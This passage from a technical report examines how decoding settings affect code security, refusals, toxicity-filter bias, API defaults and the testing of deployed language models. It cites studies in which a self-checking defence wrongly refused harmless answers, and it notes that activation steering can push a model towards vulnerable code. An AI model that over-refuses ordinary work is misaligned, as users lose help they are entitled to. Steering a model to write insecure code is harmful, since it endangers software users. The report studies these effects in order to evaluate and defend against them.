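| CodeGen-2.7B, with rules | 61.1 | 51.3 | 84 |
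| Llama3-8B, top-p | 74.4 | 46.5 | 63 |
| Llama3-8B, beam sampling | 82.2 | 49.9 | 61 |
| Llama3-8B, with rules | 72.2 | 58.5 | 81 |
| CodeLlama-34B, top-p | 75.5 | 44.5 | 59 |
| CodeLlama-34B, beam sampling | 81.7 | 49.0 | 60 |
| CodeLlama-34B, with rules | 69.8 | 60.9 | 87 |

Beam sampling, which favours probable text, produced more programs that both worked and were secure in six of the seven open models, mainly because more programs worked. The share of working programs that were secure rose in four models and fell in three, by about five percentage points at most. The rules raised that share by about 20 to 30 points in the models shown, because they target security directly.

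With the rules, fewer of the larger models' programs worked. The rules also take effort to write, although Fu, Baker and colleagues consider an undergraduate security course sufficient preparation. Knowing which rule to write is harder. The researchers knew which vulnerability each prompt was likely to provoke, but a programmer asking for an ordinary web page usually doesn't. A phrase can also appear in the wrong place, as when a program checks whether a value is missing only after using it. Getting ten texts that satisfied the rules sometimes required generating up to 100.

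Later methods try to learn the preference for secure code instead of relying on written rules. DeepGuard adjusts the token scores by the same amount at every step, which adds almost no computing time, but Huang and colleagues present it as a complement to searches that need more computation. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) argues that all such protection depends on the decoding procedure and adds computation each time the model runs. It proposes changing the model's weights so that ordinary decoding is enough.

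Other researchers change the model's internal activity as it writes. Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, steer some of the network's components towards both security and correctness. Across five types of vulnerability, this reduced the vulnerability rate by an average of 26.9% and improved correctness by 7.5%, outperforming their prompting and fine-tuning baselines. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports that steering a model towards vulnerable code is easier than towards secure code. Anyone who can adjust a model's internal activity can therefore misuse the technique.

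### Refusing too much and silencing the wrong text

A judge that wrongly rejects safe answers makes a system less useful. Xu and colleagues tested a defence in which the model checks whether its own output is harmful. With Vicuna, this barely affected the score on MT-Bench, a set of ordinary tasks marked from 1 to 10. With Llama 2, the score fell from 6.38 to 1.31, apparently because the check kept misclassifying harmless answers as harmful. Drawing more samples doesn't solve this problem if the judge rejects every answer on the topic.

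SafeDecoding had a much milder effect. It lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.70 to 6.63 for Vicuna and from 6.38 to 6.07 for Llama 2, and added 3% to 7% to the time per token. But ordinary tasks are an easier test of over-refusal than innocent questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a process on a computer.

Toxicity filters can also suppress harmless text by or about minorities. In 2021, Albert Xu and colleagues found that detoxifying a language model made it worse at handling African American English and text that mentions minority identities. Johannes Welbl and colleagues reported a similar loss the same year. They also found that when the automatic tool gave a detoxified model's text a high toxicity score, human raters often disagreed.

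The DExperts formula shows how this can happen. If insults in the training comments often target a particular group, the anti-expert will give the group's name a higher probability than the expert does. Where the anti-expert's probability is twice the expert's, α = 2 cuts the name's weight to a quarter, even in a harmless sentence about a wedding. A developer who measures success with Perspective API, which has a similar bias, could record the suppression as an improvement.

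## Setting the defaults of a deployed system

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can use any of the decoding methods described so far. A company that rents a model through a provider's application programming interface (API) has fewer options. By late 2026, the three largest American providers no longer supported changes to the temperature of their most capable models.

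### What developers can still change

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from every request unless they have set its reasoning effort to "none". Reasoning effort controls how long a model works on a draft before it answers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* and Google's guide to the latest Gemini models give similar advice.

| Models | Temperature and top-p |
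|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | not available, because these models always reason |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | available only with reasoning effort "none" |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | developers should omit them; some values cause an error |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | the API ignores them |
| Gemini 4 | developers should remove them |
| Open-weight models | any value; for reasoning models, developers usually recommend 0.6 to 1 |

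Providers withdrew these settings in stages. In the forum thread *GPT-5 models*, a user quotes an error message that rejects a temperature of 0.2 and allows only the default of 1. Anthropic let users of Claude Sonnet 4.5 set either temperature or top-p, but not both. Claude Opus 4.7 then rejected every value except the default, according to *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026). Google first advised developers to leave Gemini 3's temperature at 1, then deprecated the settings on 21 July 2026 and plans to return an error for them in future model generations. Google Cloud's migration guide tells developers to remove the sampling settings but, further down, still suggests experimenting with them.

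OpenAI also tells developers to stop requesting token log-probabilities when reasoning is on, so they can't rank GPT-6 Astra's answers by sequence probability. They can still take a vote among answers or group them by meaning, since both methods need only the finished text.

### Why providers prefer their own settings

Google's stated reason is that the model manages its own sampling for the best results. *Temperature vs thinking level for LLM products* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2026) reports a more specific reason: a lower temperature can trap Gemini 3's hidden draft in a loop and make its mathematics worse. This is consistent with the loops Pipis and colleagues found in open reasoning models.

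Training is another likely reason, because reinforcement learning rewards sampled answers and so tunes a reasoning model for sampling at the temperature used in training. Suppose that at each of 20 points in a draft, the model has a 0.3 chance of stopping to check its work. A sampled draft contains six checks on average, and only about one in 1,250 contains none. A greedy draft never contains any, because continuing is more probable at every point.

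For more consistent answers, Google suggests putting explicit rules for the task in a system instruction, a standing text placed before the user's prompt. If this raises the probability of the required format from 0.9 to 0.99, one answer in 100 will still have the wrong format. Developers who require the right format every time also need to check the output.

### Why temperature 0 doesn't always repeat itself

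Greedy decoding involves no random draw, but the probabilities can vary slightly between runs. Computers store a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

A model performs many such sums for every token. To save time, providers process requests from several users together in a batch, and the hardware may add the numbers in a different order depending on the batch size, which varies with how busy the service is. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified this as the main reason the same request can produce different text at temperature 0.

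Rounding differences are tiny and matter only when the two most likely tokens are almost equally likely. But once one token changes, the model continues from different text. If rounding changes one token in 1,000, a 20-token answer will differ from an earlier run about 2% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about 63% of the time.

Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* calls responses at temperature 0 "mostly deterministic". Google Cloud also warns that fixing the seed, the number that starts the random draws, doesn't guarantee identical output. Anthropic reportedly says temperature 0 never guaranteed identical output on its models.

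### The case for a low default

Temperature 0 makes debugging and testing easier, even though its answers don't always repeat. A programmer investigating a complaint about an answer given at temperature 0 can often reproduce it by sending the same prompt. Under sampling, reproducing an answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes 1,000 attempts on average. Regression tests, which compare a program's output before and after a change, also give fewer false alarms when the output varies less by chance.

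Low temperature also makes harmful answers rarer when the safe answer is more probable. The argument for low temperature is strongest for short, fixed tasks such as copying a date from an invoice, where the model nearly always ranks the right answer first and is unlikely to get stuck in a loop.

Reproducibility is a weaker reason to choose a low temperature when the purpose is auditing, because running a request again can't show what a user saw if the provider has since changed the model. A saved record of the prompt, model version, settings and answer can show it, whatever the temperature.

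An answer that a model gives consistently can still be unsafe. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) had seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, write 500 programs each at temperature 0. The prompts described ordinary tasks in which security matters, such as managing memory or storing passwords. Using a tool made by their own company, Cobalt AI, the researchers found a vulnerability in 55.8% of the programs, with rates from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o. For just over half of the vulnerable programs, the tool found a specific input that would trigger the flaw.

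One flaw appeared in code from all seven models. To reserve memory for n whole numbers of four bytes each, a program multiplies n by 4. In 32-bit arithmetic, results start again from zero at 2³², so n = 2³⁰ + 1 gives 4 instead of 2³² + 4. The program reserves space for one number and may then write more than a billion. Checking n first would prevent this, but none of the models consistently added a check. In a smaller test with 50 prompts and five models, asking for secure code lowered the average vulnerability rate only from 64.8% to 60.8%.

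### Testing one system and deploying another

Blain and Noiseux chose temperature 0 to make their results reproducible, and Fan and colleagues used it for most of their tests. Testing at temperature 0 can understate or overstate the harm if the product samples its answers. For the two requests in the earlier example about refusing openings, the measured harm rates would be 0% and 100%, while users at temperature 1 would see 5% and 60%.

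Fixed sampling settings remove this mismatch for the newest closed models, because testers and users get the same settings, but other mismatches remain. Companies often use a model through an intermediary such as OpenRouter, whose settings may work differently. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* says that OpenRouter ignores temperature for Claude Opus 4.7, whereas Anthropic's API returns an error. A tester who requests temperature 0 through OpenRouter would therefore get ordinary samples without a warning.

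A setting can also stop working without any change to the product's code. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash, which ignores temperature, so any product that had relied on a low temperature lost that control.

The default reasoning effort varies by model. Claude Opus 5.5 uses medium and Claude Fable 5.2 uses high, so switching between them without setting the effort changes the effort too. Fable 5.2 also has safety classifiers that decline some requests, and a developer can have Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5 answer these instead. A test of Fable 5.2 alone would record a refusal where a user might receive an answer.

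### A procedure for testing

Testers should send their prompts through the same route as users' requests, with the same system instruction, reasoning effort, tools, filters and fallback models. If the product depends on a low temperature, they can check that the setting takes effect by asking for a random word twenty times. Twenty different words would suggest that it doesn't.

They then have to divide a fixed number of answers between prompts and repeated samples. With m prompts and k answers to each, the standard error of the average rate of harm is

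√((B + W/k) / m)

where B is the variance of the risk between prompts and W is the average variance of a single answer within a prompt. Suppose half of the prompts have a 2% risk and half have a 38% risk, which gives B = 0.0324 and W = 0.1276. Spending 1,000 answers on 1,000 prompts gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. Spending them on 100 prompts with ten answers each gives 2.1 points.

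Sampling one answer per prompt is therefore better for measuring the average rate of harm, but it can't show which prompts sometimes produce harmful answers. A tester can measure both by running a large set of prompts once and a smaller set many times. The tester should report the average rate of harm, the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer, the number of samples behind that share, and the rate of empty, looping or cut-off answers.

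An automatic judge usually has to read all this, so people should check a sample of its decisions. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates label more than 120 claims from ten answers about research papers, which took about ten hours. The students agreed 92.5% of the time on whether the cited source supported the claim. The automatic judge matched their agreed labels 87.9% of the time. A difference of one or two points between settings means little if it could come from the judge's mistakes.

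Any change to the model, route, effort, instructions or filter calls for a new test. Google Cloud advises developers who upgrade to repeat the evaluations they ran when they first built the product and then, if necessary, to try the new version on live traffic. If the live results are very different from the evaluation results, the test set needs new cases to cover what it missed.

### A decision for three products

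The following example compares temperature 0, a provider's default sampling, and default sampling with an outside check. It uses an imaginary model that accepts any temperature. All the inputs are illustrative except the figures credited to a source.

The first product is a code assistant, tested on security-sensitive tasks. At both settings, 55.8% of its programs are flawed, the rate Blain and Noiseux found at temperature 0. Suppose the assistant always writes a flawed program on 40% of tasks, does so half the time on 31.6%, and never does on the rest.

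The check is a separate request for the model to review the finished program. In the study, models recognised 70 of 89 of their own flawed programs this way. Conventional scanners would be a poor substitute. Six of them together missed 88 of 90 proven flaws, although Cobalt AI's tool had selected those flaws. The models reviewed only flawed programs, so the study doesn't show how often they would reject secure ones, and the example assumes 20%.

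The second product answers questions about documents of 128,000 tokens. Loops ruin 14% of answers at temperature 0 and 2% at the default, close to the rates that Roig measured for Llama 3.1 8B. Of the finished answers, 8% are false at temperature 0 and 9% at the default. At the default, 6% of questions always get a false answer and another 12% get one a quarter of the time. A second model checks each answer against the documents. It catches 80% of the false answers and wrongly rejects 5% of the true ones.

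The third is an open chat service. For 2% of the harmful requests it receives, the service gives a harmful answer 80% of the time at the default temperature and every time at temperature 0. For another 20%, it gives a harmful answer 1% of the time at the default and never at temperature 0. Loops ruin 1% of answers to ordinary requests at temperature 0 and 0.2% at the default. A classifier catches 95% of harmful answers and wrongly blocks 0.5% of ordinary ones.

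When the check rejects a program or a document answer, the system retries, making up to three attempts in all, and then returns nothing. The chat service returns a stock refusal immediately. The model costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens, Google's prices for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Each of the two outside models costs $0.30 and $2.50 for the same amounts, the prices of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

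In the table, "ten users" is the share of prompts for which at least one of ten people sending the same prompt gets a harmful output. For the chat service, the two harm columns cover harmful requests, and the "no answer" column covers ordinary requests.

| Product | Method | Harmful outputs | Ten users | No answer | Cost per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | T = 0 | 55.8% | 55.8% | 0% | $10.50 |
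| Code | default | 55.8% | 71.6% | 0% | $10.50 |
| Code | default with check | 26.4% | 67.5% | 23.5% | $32.10 |
| Documents | T = 0 | 6.9% | 6.9% | 14.0% | $198 |
| Documents | default | 8.8% | 17.3% | 2.0% | $195 |
| Documents | default with check | 3.7% | 11.8% | 3.3% | $276 |
| Chat | T = 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% | $5.51 |
| Chat | default | 1.8% | 3.9% | 0.2% | $5.30 |
| Chat | default with check | 0.09% | 0.8% | 0.7% | $5.78 |

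For the code assistant, temperature changes only how the flaws are spread among users. The check halves the number of flawed programs, but the second and third attempts reduce this benefit because, when every draft is flawed, each new draft is another chance for the check to miss the flaw. With a single attempt, only 11.9% of requests would produce a flawed program, but 52.7% would produce nothing. One attempt is better than three if letting a flaw through is more than about twice as bad as handing the task back to a programmer.

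For documents, temperature 0 gives slightly fewer false answers than the unchecked default but seven times as many missing ones, so it is better only if a false answer is more than about six times as bad as a missing one. The loops cause this result. If they affected fewer than about 3% of answers at temperature 0, it would give more correct answers than the unchecked default, so it would suit a model that handles short documents without looping. With long documents, the check more than halves the false answers but costs about 40% more, nearly all of it for rereading the documents.

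The chat classifier reads only a short exchange, so it adds about 9% to the cost, and it removes 95% of the harmful answers. The percentage added would be lower with a more expensive model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists $10 and $50 per million tokens, and Anthropic charges $8 and $40 for Claude Fable 5.2, five to seven times the prices used here.

Temperature 0 does better when many people send the same harmful request. If 1,000 users sent the same one, at least one of them would get a harmful answer for 22% of such requests with default sampling, 9.9% with default sampling and the check, and 2% at temperature 0. That advantage disappears if users reword their requests, as people looking for a harmful answer will. Default sampling with the check is therefore the better choice for a public chat service.
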